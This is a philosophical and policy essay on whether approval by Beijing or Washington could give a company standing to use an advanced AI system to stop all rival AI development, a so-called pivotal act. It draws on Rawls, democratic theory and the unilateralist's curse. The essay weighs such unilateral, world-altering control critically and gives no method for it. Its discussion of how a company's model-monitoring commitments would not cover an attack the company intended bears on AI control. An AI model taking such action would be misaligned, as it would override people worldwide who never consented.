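# Whether Approval by an Authoritarian State Gives Standing for World-Altering AI Action

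## The question and its terms

A world-altering AI action is a use of artificial intelligence by one actor that durably changes the options or safety of people everywhere. The usual example is stopping all rival AI development. Whether a government's approval could entitle anyone to take such an action is a question for political philosophy and international law as much as for AI policy. The question comes up most often about China, which is an authoritarian state, meaning that the public cannot remove its rulers through free and competitive elections. A similar question applies to democracies, since an American president's approval would also leave most of the world's people without a say.

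Suppose that a company in Hangzhou has built an AI system well ahead of any other. Its managers tell the Communist Party leadership in Beijing that the system could stop every other developer in the world from building a comparable one, and keep stopping them. The leadership debates and approves the proposal. Some weeks later, no laboratory in San Francisco, London or Seoul can build such a system. Now suppose instead that the company is in California, the president of the United States approves the proposal, and the laboratories that lose the ability are in Beijing, Hangzhou, London and Seoul. A schoolteacher in Lagos is in much the same position either way, because people she had no part in choosing have decided who will control the technology.

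The case specifies the result but not the means. If the means were wrong no matter who used them, that would settle the matter regardless of approval, so we assume that they injure nobody. We also assume that the leaders are sincere and believe that a race among several developers would end in catastrophe.

China is the authoritarian state where this case is most likely to arise. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and perhaps two months further behind if models that American companies have not yet released are counted. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI capabilities, finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent.

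Much of the American argument about whether to slow down depends on that gap. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that democracies can slow their development only as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes allows. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the fear behind this view, that an authoritarian government might build history's most powerful technology. Anyone with this fear assumes that it matters who decides, as well as what they decide. The lead also makes the American version of the case the more likely one for now.

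### Approval, law, legitimacy and standing

Authorization is a decision to permit or order an act, made by a body with power over the actor. The leadership's decision in the test case is an authorization. Legality is conformity with the applicable law, which may be domestic, international or both. Domestic legitimacy is a government's right to rule its own people and to speak for them.

Standing is an entitlement to decide or act on behalf of others that gives them reason to accept the act as done for them and not merely to them. It always concerns particular people and a particular matter. A mother, for example, has standing to decide her daughter's schooling but not the schooling of the child next door. People still have reason to accept a decision made with standing when they disagree with it, as a voter on the losing side of a fair referendum does.

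Legality, authorization, domestic legitimacy and standing do not always occur together. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, the decision is legal, the proper body has taken it, and the state behind it has a right to govern Americans. But a Brazilian firm with debts in dollars may go bankrupt as a result, and it has no reason to regard the decision as taken on its behalf. A military junta may rewrite the laws and then obey them all, so that its acts are legal but it lacks domestic legitimacy. An elected government may order surveillance that its own constitution forbids, so that the order is authorized by a legitimate government but illegal. If villagers in the path of a dam elect three neighbors to negotiate for them, the three have standing alone, with no ministry's approval and no statute that mentions their committee.

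Authorization alone is the weakest of the four. A gang leader who orders a robbery authorizes it, because he has power over the robbers. Showing that Beijing or Washington approved an act therefore establishes very little without a further ground.

### What an emergency excuses

A man smells smoke, breaks down his neighbor's door and puts out the fire. He has no right to decide what happens in that house, but nobody sensible blames him. The danger is real and immediate, he can't reach the owner in time, he does no more than the danger requires, and he is ready to explain himself and pay for the door. None of these conditions depends on who he is, so a passing burglar who did the same would have the same excuse.

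In the test case, if the only argument for stopping every other developer is that catastrophe was weeks away, that argument excuses anyone who could have prevented it. Approval from Beijing or Washington then adds nothing to the justification, except perhaps some evidence that a second party looked at the danger.

An emergency is also only a temporary excuse. A man who breaks down a door to rescue someone may not then move in. The actor in the test case stops the others and can go on stopping them, which is closer to ruling than to rescuing. An emergency might excuse the first weeks of this, but in the years afterwards the actor needs standing or has to hand the power to somebody who has it.

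Having standing to make a decision does not make the decision right. A guardian with a valid court appointment might invest a child's inheritance in a friend's failing restaurant. The child could later complain that the guardian chose badly and broke a duty, but not that a stranger made the decision. Similarly, an assembly that represented all of humanity might vote to halt AI development because of a bad forecast, and the mistake would be humanity's own.

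### Pivotal acts and the unilateralist's curse

Writers on AI risk call such an act a "pivotal act", by which they mostly mean a single act that ends the period of acute danger from AI, for instance by ensuring that nobody can build an unsafe system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, formally defined the term on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. According to the essay *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, his definition covered actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and he marked the term as guarded, meaning that readers should not stretch it.

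That definition includes the good outcome, so a plan that stops every rival and then goes badly was never a pivotal act. Nobody can be sure at the moment of approval whether a plan will turn out to be one. The definition also doesn't specify who acts. Someone could be right that an act would be pivotal and still have no answer to the schoolteacher in Lagos. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should deal with many parties at once, makes the same distinction between two obstacles to unilateral solutions. Whoever devises one cannot foresee how everyone else will adapt, and legitimacy can rule it out even when the prediction is correct.

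Sincere actors have a further reason to doubt that they are correct. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who can each take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgment of the step's value to everyone, someone will take it more often than is good. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working version of the same paper, gives the example of twenty technologically advanced nations, any of which could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it. The other estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global temperature falls by almost a degree.

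Their model is short. The step has a true value V to the world, which nobody knows. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, a single actor mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of the N actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Let V be −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so that a typical error is about as large as the harm. The formula then gives these figures:

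| Actors able to take the step | Chance that at least one takes it | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.0 |
| 2 | 29% | −0.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.0 |
| 20 | 97% | +0.9 |

With twenty actors, the most optimistic one judges the step to be almost as good as it is actually bad. No one in the model is selfish, and no one's estimates are biased. The problem comes from selection, because the actor who goes ahead tends to be the one who most overrates the step.

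*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the curse in the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Each developer believes its rivals' safety precautions are worse than its own, concludes that it must get there first for everyone's sake, and speeds up, which raises the combined risk. Both versions of the test case start from such a belief, held in Beijing about California or in Washington about Hangzhou.

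A government's approval could weaken the curse. If the company may act only when the leadership has independently reached the same view, a harmful step requires both to be wrong, and on the figures above its chance falls from 16 percent to about 2.5. An unelected government can provide this benefit, but its judgment must be independent, and officials who know only what the company has told them will tend to repeat its errors. With two governments, each approving its own company, the chance of a harmful step rises again to about 5 percent.

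Bostrom and colleagues discuss stronger remedies. Actors can pool what they know. Each can also correct for its position by asking what the step is probably worth, given that everyone else has declined it. If the true values of possible steps scatter around zero as widely as the errors do, an actor who is one of two should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and one of four only on an estimate above 1. The actors can also agree to let one party decide. Even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting the tallest person able to act decide. Bostrom and colleagues do not recommend this rule, because it gives no protection against the tallest person's own errors and few people would accept it. They prefer deference to existing laws and institutions that discourage solitary action.

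The tallest-person rule helps separate two things that approval might do, which are removing the unilateralist's curse and giving standing. Suppose every developer on Earth agreed to act only with Beijing's permission. The curse would disappear, but it would also disappear if they had all chosen Washington or the mayor of Reykjavik, because all that matters is that everybody obeys a single decider. If the developers and their governments had made the agreement freely, any standing the decider had would come from that agreement.

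Giving every party a veto doesn't solve the problem, because the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If a step is worth +1 to the world and any of twenty parties can block it, the chance that at least one does, given the same errors, is again 97 percent. Requiring every government's consent for world-altering actions would therefore mean that good ones almost never happen.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. This objection is strong where others can undo a mistake, but weaker here, because the curse is worse for irreversible steps and the actor in the test case can prevent anyone from reversing what it did.

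### Two questions

Anyone who argues that approval gives standing in the test case has to address whether this government speaks for its own people and whether it may decide for people it does not govern. The first question concerns roughly one person in six worldwide if the government is China's, or one in twenty-four if it is the American one, and the second concerns everyone else.

Whether a government represents its own people is a separate question from whether it acts on behalf of outsiders. The Federal Reserve acts for Americans, not for a Brazilian firm affected by its decisions. The reverse is rarer, but a dictatorship's soldiers can act on behalf of a foreign town that asked them to keep the peace, even if their government has a poor claim to represent the soldiers' own families. It therefore takes further argument to get from whether a government was elected to whether it may decide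 for the world.

Seven grounds could supply one:

- Democratic approval, which gives citizens a share in their government's decisions and so raises the matter of how far that share reaches.
- Decency, from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that some nondemocratic societies deserve respect as equals if they are peaceful, secure basic human rights and consult their members.
- Merit, the claim of political meritocracy that power should go to people selected for ability and virtue, which studies of Chinese officials can partly check.
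- Control, since international law generally treats whoever in fact governs a territory as its government.
- Consent, for which opinion surveys in China and abroad are the nearest available evidence.
- Precedent, in the decisions with worldwide effects that governments of both kinds have already taken alone.
- China's own proposals for governing AI, among them the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026.

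## What a democratic decision gives its authors, and whom it leaves out

The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks an elected government's approval reflects equality among citizens in a way that a party leadership's approval does not. *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from the facts that in any society people's interests conflict, each person tends to mistake what suits them for what suits everybody, and people still disagree after honest argument. A ruler who settles such disagreements alone treats everyone else's judgment as worth less than his own. When citizens have equal votes and a fair chance to join the debate, each can see that the others treat them as an equal. Christiano thinks the result binds even a citizen who loses the vote, because by disobeying she would put her own judgment above that of her fellow citizens.

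Christiano applies his argument for an equal say to people who share what he calls a common world, where everyone's basic interests depend about equally on the same laws and institutions. Ohioans and Texans share one. A nurse in Manila is outside it when Congress changes the rules for American farm loans, so she loses little by having no vote on them. But if one government takes lasting control of the most powerful technology on Earth, she may have as much at stake as anyone in Ohio. Christiano's reasoning then supports her claim to an equal say, which the president's approval doesn't give her.

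David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), objects that equality can't be the whole answer, because tossing a coin would treat everyone equally too. He thinks elections have authority because debate and voting tend to find better answers than a coin would, and because all qualified points of view can accept the case for them. A point of view is qualified unless it is unreasonable in some disabling way, as a racist's is. He thinks rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people can dispute who the experts are. He models democratic authority on the jury. The verdict of a fair trial binds the jailer even if the jury got it wrong, and a neighbor who knows better may not lock up a man the jury acquitted.

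Estlund's test protects anyone whom others claim a right to command, including foreigners. An election that passes the test at home may still fail it abroad, just as an Ohio jury has no authority to try a man in Lagos, however carefully it deliberates. A Nigerian may accept the whole case for democracy and still reasonably object to living under the results of an election in which she had no vote.

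Elected governments must also explain themselves in public, tolerate open opposition and risk losing office. The schoolteacher in Lagos benefits somewhat from the first two. She can read the president's reasons and check his facts, although keeping American industry ahead gives her no reason to accept his decision. An opposition senator can raise her objections with the president's officials, and her own government can lobby that senator. But she has no say in removing the president, and removal comes too late to prevent an irreversible act. At most, a new president might give up the control that the old one took.

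### The all-affected principle

Many theories of democracy start from a fixed group of citizens in a fixed territory. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) considers starting instead from the idea that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. A maxim of Roman law similarly held that everyone must approve what touches everyone. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that the idea is appealing because people who have a say in the decisions that shape their lives can manage shared risks together, while people without one are subject to forces they barely control.

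In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, the political theorist Goodin argues that the principle of giving a vote to everyone a decision affects is circular. Who is affected depends on what the voters choose, and what they choose depends on who votes. Suppose a village votes on damming a river and turns the dam down. People downstream are unaffected, so leaving them out seems fair, but it would have been unfair if the village had approved the dam. Goodin's solution is to give a vote to everyone whom any of the available choices could affect, which on large matters is nearly everybody.

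*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. That is a serious problem for someone drawing a school district, but it hardly matters in the test case, where narrow readings also take in the whole world. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, for example, bases people's claims on their essential interests in self-development and self-determination, and a permanent monopoly on advanced AI could affect both. A stricter rival principle gives a say only to people whom a government coerces. Developers in London and Seoul qualify because the actor stops their work against their will, and so does anyone who might have started a laboratory later.

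Being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a woman to whom four men have proposed. Her choice will change all their lives, but they have no right to vote on it, because whom she marries is hers to decide. A defender of the test case might argue that stopping a dangerous race is similar, since nobody has a right to endanger everyone else. This is a fair defense of ending the danger but, like the excuse of an emergency, it doesn't justify the years of control afterwards.

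The principle also counts against the developers whom the actor stops. A laboratory racing to build superhuman AI exposes the schoolteacher in Lagos to a risk that nobody asked her to accept, and a government that lets it race is deciding for her too. The actor can fairly point out that she had no say before, which shows that the laboratories lack standing, but displacing them doesn't give the actor standing.

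### How many people nobody asked

*World Population Prospects* (United Nations, 2024) projects a world population of about 8.3 billion for 2026, with 1.41 billion people in China and 349 million in the United States. The table is based on the most generous assumption possible, that every resident of a country, including children, has agreed to the plan. The table's last row uses a count from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of V-Dem, a Gothenburg-based research project that scores countries' institutions using surveys of experts.

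| People who all agree | Share of humanity | Share left unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the United States | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| Everyone in China | 17.0% | 83.0% |
| Everyone in both | 21.2% | 78.8% |
| Everyone in a democracy | 26% | 74% |

Unanimous Chinese consent would cover four times as many people as unanimous American consent, but neither government would get anything close to unanimity. About 77 million Americans voted for the president in 2024, slightly under 1 percent of humanity, and they weren't voting on this plan. In China, nobody would have voted at all. Even if every democracy held a referendum and every resident agreed, three-quarters of humanity would have had no part in the decision.

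A head count treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that weights each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. Under that rule, the 349 million Americans would hold half the votes only if the average American had about 23 times as much at stake as the average person among the 7.95 billion elsewhere. For the Chinese to hold half, the average Chinese person would need about five times as much at stake as the average person outside China. Neither difference is plausible if the danger is a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere.

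Outsiders also cannot count on voters to look after them. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* describes Britain before the Reform Act of 1832, when the *Poor Man's Guardian* expected that the middle classes, once they could vote, would help the poor win the vote too. Instead, the new voters wanted to preserve institutions they had previously attacked.

### Sign-off in Beijing

In China a handful of people would approve the plan. According to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), the Politburo and its Standing Committee, with Xi Jinping at the center, set the direction for AI. The State Council, the government's cabinet, turns it into policies, and provinces and cities carry them out. The Standing Committee has seven members and meets in private, so outsiders would probably not know whether any of them had objected.

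Two other Party bodies might have a role. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the leadership created in 2023 to direct national science policy, could prepare the technical case. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the armed forces and would be involved if the plan needed military hackers. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the commission's vice-chairmen, on corruption charges, and an officer who opposed one of Xi's plans could expect little protection.

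The constitution makes the National People's Congress, which has almost 3,000 deputies, the highest organ of state power. It meets in full for about a week each spring and has never voted down a bill from the leadership. In 2018 it voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the limit on presidential terms. The leadership could approve the plan in the test case without consulting the Congress.

The company may be a better check than the legislature. Cheng and Lim find that the Chinese state usually holds only a minority stake in private AI firms and leaves daily management to them, often under their founders. It influences large decisions through board seats and preferred shares. A founder in Hangzhou could therefore raise doubts or work slowly. It is uncertain how far he could go, because Cheng and Lim caution that public documents don't reveal every channel of state influence. Once the Standing Committee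 has decided, no court, newspaper or opposition party in China could openly stop the plan. Nord and colleagues class the country as a closed autocracy, the least democratic of their four categories.

### Sign-off in Washington

An American president could approve the plan almost as privately. If he treated it as a covert action, federal law would require him to sign a written finding and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, normally in advance. In extraordinary circumstances he may inform only eight members, and none of them can veto the operation. If the military carried out the plan as a sensitive cyber operation, the Pentagon would have 48 hours afterwards to notify Congress. Congress can refuse money, hold hearings or pass a law against the plan, but only once enough members know about it.

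Courts can stop a president in advance if someone brings them a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their communications. Anyone suing over a secret plan against foreign laboratories would face the same obstacle. Foreigners abroad would also face the Court's 2020 ruling that they have no rights under the US Constitution.

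The White House accord of September 2026 would add little. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company undertakes to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony but did not sign.

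The companies' controls are supposed to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, so an attack on rival laboratories that both the company and the president intended would not violate that commitment. The board committee might help, since its members could learn of the plan in time to refuse, but they answer to the company, and no one in the arrangement represents people abroad. The president might not need much persuading. IANS reports that at the signing, Trump said of the technology that "you're probably not going to have a second place."

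Nord and colleagues class the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one for the first time in over 50 years, but note that it might still belong in the higher category. V-Dem scores the country 0.75 for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025 on its liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. The uncertainty range for the 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62. That score places the United States 51st of 179 countries, still far above China, which is in the bottom tenth. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators call the cut-offs between categories arbitrary.

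The scores that make up the index are therefore more informative than the label. The score for Congress as a check on the president fell from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025, and freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73 in two years. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The scores for elections did not change, partly because V-Dem's experts reassess them only in election years. This pattern is the worst for foreigners, who can't vote in American elections but might have benefited from an alert Congress and a confident press.

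### What a free press is worth to outsiders

The best argument that democracy matters to foreigners is that they too benefit from the information a free press uncovers. In late December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new respiratory illness. Police reprimanded him within days, and the Chinese authorities didn't confirm until January 20 that the illness was spreading between people. The whole world would have gained from a press free to follow up his warning. If a government were planning to take control of advanced AI, people everywhere would want the engineers involved to be able to talk to reporters.

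Public objections have also stopped uses of AI in advance. Zeng (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*, found that privacy concerns had led Europe and the United States to pause or even ban some facial recognition, while the main barriers in China were technical. The objectors were defending their own privacy, though, and it is less clear that they would do as much for people elsewhere.

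American operations against foreigners have tended to become public late. The nearest precedent for the test case, on a far smaller scale, is Stuxnet, a computer worm that American and Israeli agencies reportedly built to wreck Iran's uranium centrifuges. A security firm in Belarus discovered it in 2010, after it had done its damage, and the *New York Times* described the American role two years later. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 exposed an internet surveillance program that had been running for about six years, and led President Obama to extend some privacy protections to foreigners the following year. But the *Times* had earlier held back a story about warrantless wiretapping for more than a year, after the White House asked it not to publish.

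How much openness helps depends on how long a plan has to stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has a 5 percent chance of leaking each month in Washington and a 1 percent chance in Beijing. The chance that it leaks within n months is then 1 − 0.95^n in Washington and 1 − 0.99^n in Beijing. Over two years that is 71 percent against 21 percent. Over two months it is 10 percent against 2 percent, so the plan would very probably stay secret in both countries. Training an advanced system takes many months and many people, but the decision to turn it on rivals could come at the end and involve very few of them, so reporters might know all about the system without learning of the plan.

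A leak must also reach someone who is willing and able to act on it. American voters who learned that their president was about to secure a permanent lead over China might well approve. Foreign governments could still use the warning to protect their laboratories, demand negotiations or threaten retaliation. Such warnings are the main benefit outsiders get from American openness, and they give a schoolteacher in Lagos a reason to prefer that the leading company be in California rather than Hangzhou. That reason is weaker than it was in 2024, and it concerns her chances of being warned. Her preference does not give a company in either place permission to act.

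## Rawls's test for nondemocratic peoples, applied to China

Elected governments may sometimes owe an unelected government the same respect they owe each other. John Rawls (1999) made the best-known argument for this view in *The Law of Peoples*, concluding that liberal democracies should accept as equals some societies that are not liberal democracies. If China is one of those societies, other governments cannot dismiss its leaders' decisions merely because the leaders were not elected.

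### Five kinds of society

Rawls sorts societies into five types:

- Liberal peoples are constitutional democracies that secure their citizens' basic rights and answer to them at elections.
- Decent peoples are not liberal, but they are peaceful, honor human rights and give their members a substantial part in political decisions.
- Outlaw states wage war for their own advantage or violate the human rights of people in their territory.
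- Burdened societies have a history, economy or social structure that makes a liberal or decent government very hard to achieve.
- Benevolent absolutisms honor human rights but give their members no meaningful role in political decisions.

Liberal and decent peoples make up Rawls's Society of Peoples, whose members deal with one another as equals under shared rules. He writes of peoples and not states because he denies governments the traditional powers of states to wage war whenever it serves their interests and to treat the people inside their borders as they like. A people has a just or decent government, members who want to live under it together, and a moral character. It offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them even when it could gain by cheating. The rulers of an ordinary state might consider only what they could gain from a lead in AI, but a people's government would also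 have to consider which uses of that lead other peoples could accept.

The shared rules come from a thought experiment in which representatives of liberal peoples choose principles for their dealings with one another, without knowing how large, rich or strong their own peoples are. Rawls thinks they would settle on eight principles, most of them familiar from international law. Under these principles, peoples are free, independent and equal, and they are parties to the agreements that bind them. They keep treaties, don't intervene in one another's affairs, go to war only in self-defense, and observe limits on how they fight. They also honor human rights and help burdened societies. Rawls then repeats the experiment with representatives of decent peoples and concludes that they would accept the same eight principles.

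### What makes a people decent

Rawls describes only one kind of decent people in detail, the decent hierarchical people. Its members take part in public life through groups, such as religious communities and professional associations, rather than as individual voters. Such a people must have no aggressive aims, and it may seek influence abroad only through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means that leave other societies independent.

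Its legal system must also meet three conditions. It must secure human rights, which for Rawls are a short list: subsistence and security, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, enough liberty of conscience to practice a religion, personal property, and similar treatment of similar cases. It must impose real moral duties, so that people can see the law as part of a scheme of cooperation and not just as orders backed by force. And its judges and officials must sincerely, and not unreasonably, believe that it serves a common good. They show this by defending the law in public, above all in court. Rawls thinks no official can reasonably hold this belief while the government systematically violates people's rights.

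Before it decides, the government must hear from a consultation hierarchy, a set of bodies that represent the society's groups. Members can object at some stage, often when their group is choosing its representatives. The government must then take the objection seriously and give a conscientious reply. Officials may not refuse to listen on the ground that the objectors are too ignorant to understand. If the reply doesn't satisfy the objectors, they may protest again and explain why, and the government must give them a fuller answer. But their objections have to stay within the society's shared idea of the common good, which a suspicious government could interpret narrowly.

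To show that all this could exist together, Rawls imagines a Muslim country named Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but people of other faiths worship without fear, keep most other civic rights and can rise to senior command in the army. Its theologians understand jihad as a spiritual struggle, and its rulers have not sought an empire. Representatives of the groups meet in assemblies where ministers must answer them. Protest has already improved the position of women, after judges agreed that the existing norms were incompatible with the common good. Rawls claims only that Kazanistan is decent, not that it is just.

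A king who feeds and protects his subjects and lets them worship as they please, but consults none of them, runs what Rawls calls a benevolent absolutism. His country may defend itself against invasion, but it is not well-ordered and has no place as an equal in the Society of Peoples, because his subjects have no part in making the decisions they must obey. Good results can't make up for this, so a defense of China based on its leaders' ability, such as the political theorist Daniel Bell's, would also need to show that those leaders genuinely consult the people.

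### Objections to the test

Many liberals think the test is too easy to pass. *Liberal Foreign Policy and the Ideal of Fair Social Cooperation* (Neufeld 2013) argues that a decent hierarchical society can never be a fair system of cooperation, and that liberal governments may therefore offer it economic incentives to liberalize. Rawls opposed such incentives as government policy because he thought a people should be free to decide its own future without pressure.

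In an earlier objection, Neufeld argued that Rawls's own reasoning implies that the unity of decent peoples depends on oppression. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls had argued that free people will always disagree about religion and philosophy, so a government can unite them behind a single doctrine only by oppressing some of them. Decent peoples also have religious minorities and dissenters, yet a single doctrine shapes their idea of the common good. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* replies that nobody can call a use of power oppressive without a benchmark. If the benchmark is the full set of liberal rights, every nonliberal society is oppressive by definition, and the argument assumes its conclusion. This reply is good as far as it goes, but Rawls's defenders still need another benchmark. The obvious candidate is his short list of human rights, so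 it matters whether that list is long enough.

Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, thinks Rawls's list of human rights is too short. Rawls treats Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as human rights proper, which leaves out freedom of expression (Article 19) and peaceful assembly and association (Article 20). A government could thus honor every right on the list and still imprison people for organizing the dissent it has promised to answer. Shang would extend the list and put societies that repress dissent in a separate category. The philosopher David Reidy, whom Shang quotes, defends a short list. He argues that if equal standing required full democratic rights, foreign powers in the 1890s would have been justified in coercing England or the United States into giving women the vote. This is a strong reason not to require universal suffrage, but a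 weaker one to leave out freedom of expression, without which a government's duty to reply to dissent means little.

Kok-Chor Tan objects to the comparison between tolerating nonliberal groups at home and tolerating decent peoples abroad, on which the whole argument depends. A liberal state tolerates a church that bars women from the priesthood because the church accepts the liberal constitution and its members can leave. A decent hierarchical people has no liberal constitution, and its members can leave only by emigrating. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination* relies on Thomas Porter's answer that the comparison rests on a duty of justification, under which liberals owe reasons to nonliberal groups, at home or abroad, that will comply with just terms for the right reasons. Porter's answer explains why a liberal government should reason with Kazanistan's rulers, but it is less clear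 what it offers a woman in Kazanistan whom those rulers have overruled.

Wenar (2004), in *The Unity of Rawls's Work*, offers a defense that does include her. He finds one principle of legitimacy in all of Rawls's books. It holds that coercive power over people is legitimate only if it follows basic institutions that those people, assumed to be decent and rational, could accept. Liberal societies must satisfy a stricter version, which assumes that citizens are free and equal. Wenar adds that rules between peoples are coercive too, so they must be acceptable to people everywhere. This principle bears directly on the test case, in which one government stops all other developers.

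Another argument for accepting decent peoples is that they may be peaceful. Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett, in a 1993 study of pairs of states between 1946 and 1986, found 32 wars, none of them between two democracies. Many explanations of this pattern, such as contented citizens, constitutional limits on leaders and trade, do not strictly require competitive elections, and a decent people could have all of these. But there are few cases to check. In *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, Förster (2012) identified only three real decent societies, Oman, Qatar and Singapore, which have about 15 million people between them. She considers the theory sound but the evidence for it rather weak.

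### China's aims abroad

The Chinese government says it pursues peaceful development and will never seek hegemony. Its record partly supports this claim. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has since invaded Grenada, Panama, Afghanistan and Iraq.

China's conduct in the South China Sea is evidence on the other side. The Philippines brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China has ratified. In 2016 the arbitration tribunal unanimously held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within its "nine-dash line", which takes in most of the sea. It also found that China had violated Philippine rights by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef and by interfering with fishing and oil exploration. It did not decide who owns the islands. China refused to take part,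 arguing among other things that it had opted out of compulsory arbitration on sea boundaries, and declared the award null and void. Its coast guard has since used water cannon on Philippine vessels, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash at Second Thomas Shoal in June 2024. A decent people could make an ambitious claim at sea, but it is hard to see how it could ratify a treaty, lose a case under it and then enforce its claim with ships.

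Taiwan raises a different difficulty, because Beijing regards the island as part of China. Most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, so Chinese officials can present pressure on it as an internal matter. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if peaceful unification becomes impossible, and the Chinese military has held several large exercises around the island since August 2022. For Rawls, though, a people has a shared wish to live under the same government and institutions of its own. Taiwan's 23 million inhabitants elect their own president and parliament. In polls by National Chengchi University in Taipei, fewer than a tenth say they favor unification, whether soon or eventually. On Rawls's account, a threat of force against them looks like a threat against another people, whatever the island's legal status.

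China therefore does not meet Rawls's requirement that a society have no aggressive aims, though it is very different from the European monarchies he describes as fighting for territory, religion and glory.

### Human rights and the law

Rawls's short list of human rights includes subsistence, and few governments have done more than China's to secure it. The World Bank estimates that the number of people in China living in extreme poverty fell by close to 800 million over about forty years.

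China's record on security and liberty is much worse. In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Its staff had interviewed 40 people from the region, 26 of whom had been held or had worked in detention facilities, and had studied Chinese laws, official documents and satellite images. The office concluded that the authorities had arbitrarily detained large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mainly Muslim groups between 2017 and 2019. It also found that allegations of torture were credible and that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

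The Chinese government replied that the centers gave vocational training to people at risk of extremism, that all the trainees had completed their courses by the end of 2019, and that the assessment relied on disinformation. The forty witnesses were not a random sample, and the office could not investigate freely on the ground, but it drew heavily on the government's own documents, which describe the detention system in some detail. Articles 5 and 9 of the Universal Declaration prohibit torture and arbitrary detention, so the findings concern rights that even Rawls's short list protects.

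Some officials in Xinjiang may have sincerely believed that the centers served the common good, since attacks by militants had killed dozens of civilians in 2013 and 2014. But Rawls also expects officials to defend their orders in court, and the authorities sent people to the centers without a criminal trial. In the summer of 2015, police had questioned or detained some 300 human rights lawyers and their associates, which left few people in China willing to argue such cases.

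### Consultation without elections

China's leaders call their system "whole-process people's democracy". Backer's *A Democratic Consultative Constitutionalism for Marxist-Leninist (Socialist) Political Systems* (2026) traces the theory through three white papers that the State Council issued at the end of 2021. The white papers describe democracy as continuous consultation through organized groups rather than periodic elections, and they recommend this model to developing countries over the American one. The Communist Party leads the process throughout and, in Backer's account, drives the policy discussion, frames the agenda and controls the guiding ideology.

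To pass Rawls's test, consultation must be able to change decisions and oblige the rulers to explain them. The system need not be democratic, since Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a people that passes, isn't a democracy. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren 2017) found that consultation in China can sometimes meet this requirement. The paper uses the term "authoritarian deliberation" for a system in which officials let citizens argue and even persuade them, but keep the power to decide.

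Several of their examples are impressive. In 2005 the city of Wenling held a deliberative poll in which a nearly random selection of residents debated its budget, and it later made the practice permanent. Haining, in Zhejiang province, set up a pool of a hundred jurors, forty of them ordinary citizens, to hear the grievances of people who had petitioned the government. The petitioners choose their jurors from the pool, and the jurors' votes become public immediately. When He proposed such juries at a workshop in Beijing in 2005, the response was that they were too idealistic. The number of official documents on public hearings in provincial capitals and other major cities rose from 193 in 2001 to 1,833 in 2010, then leveled off at around 1,500 a year.

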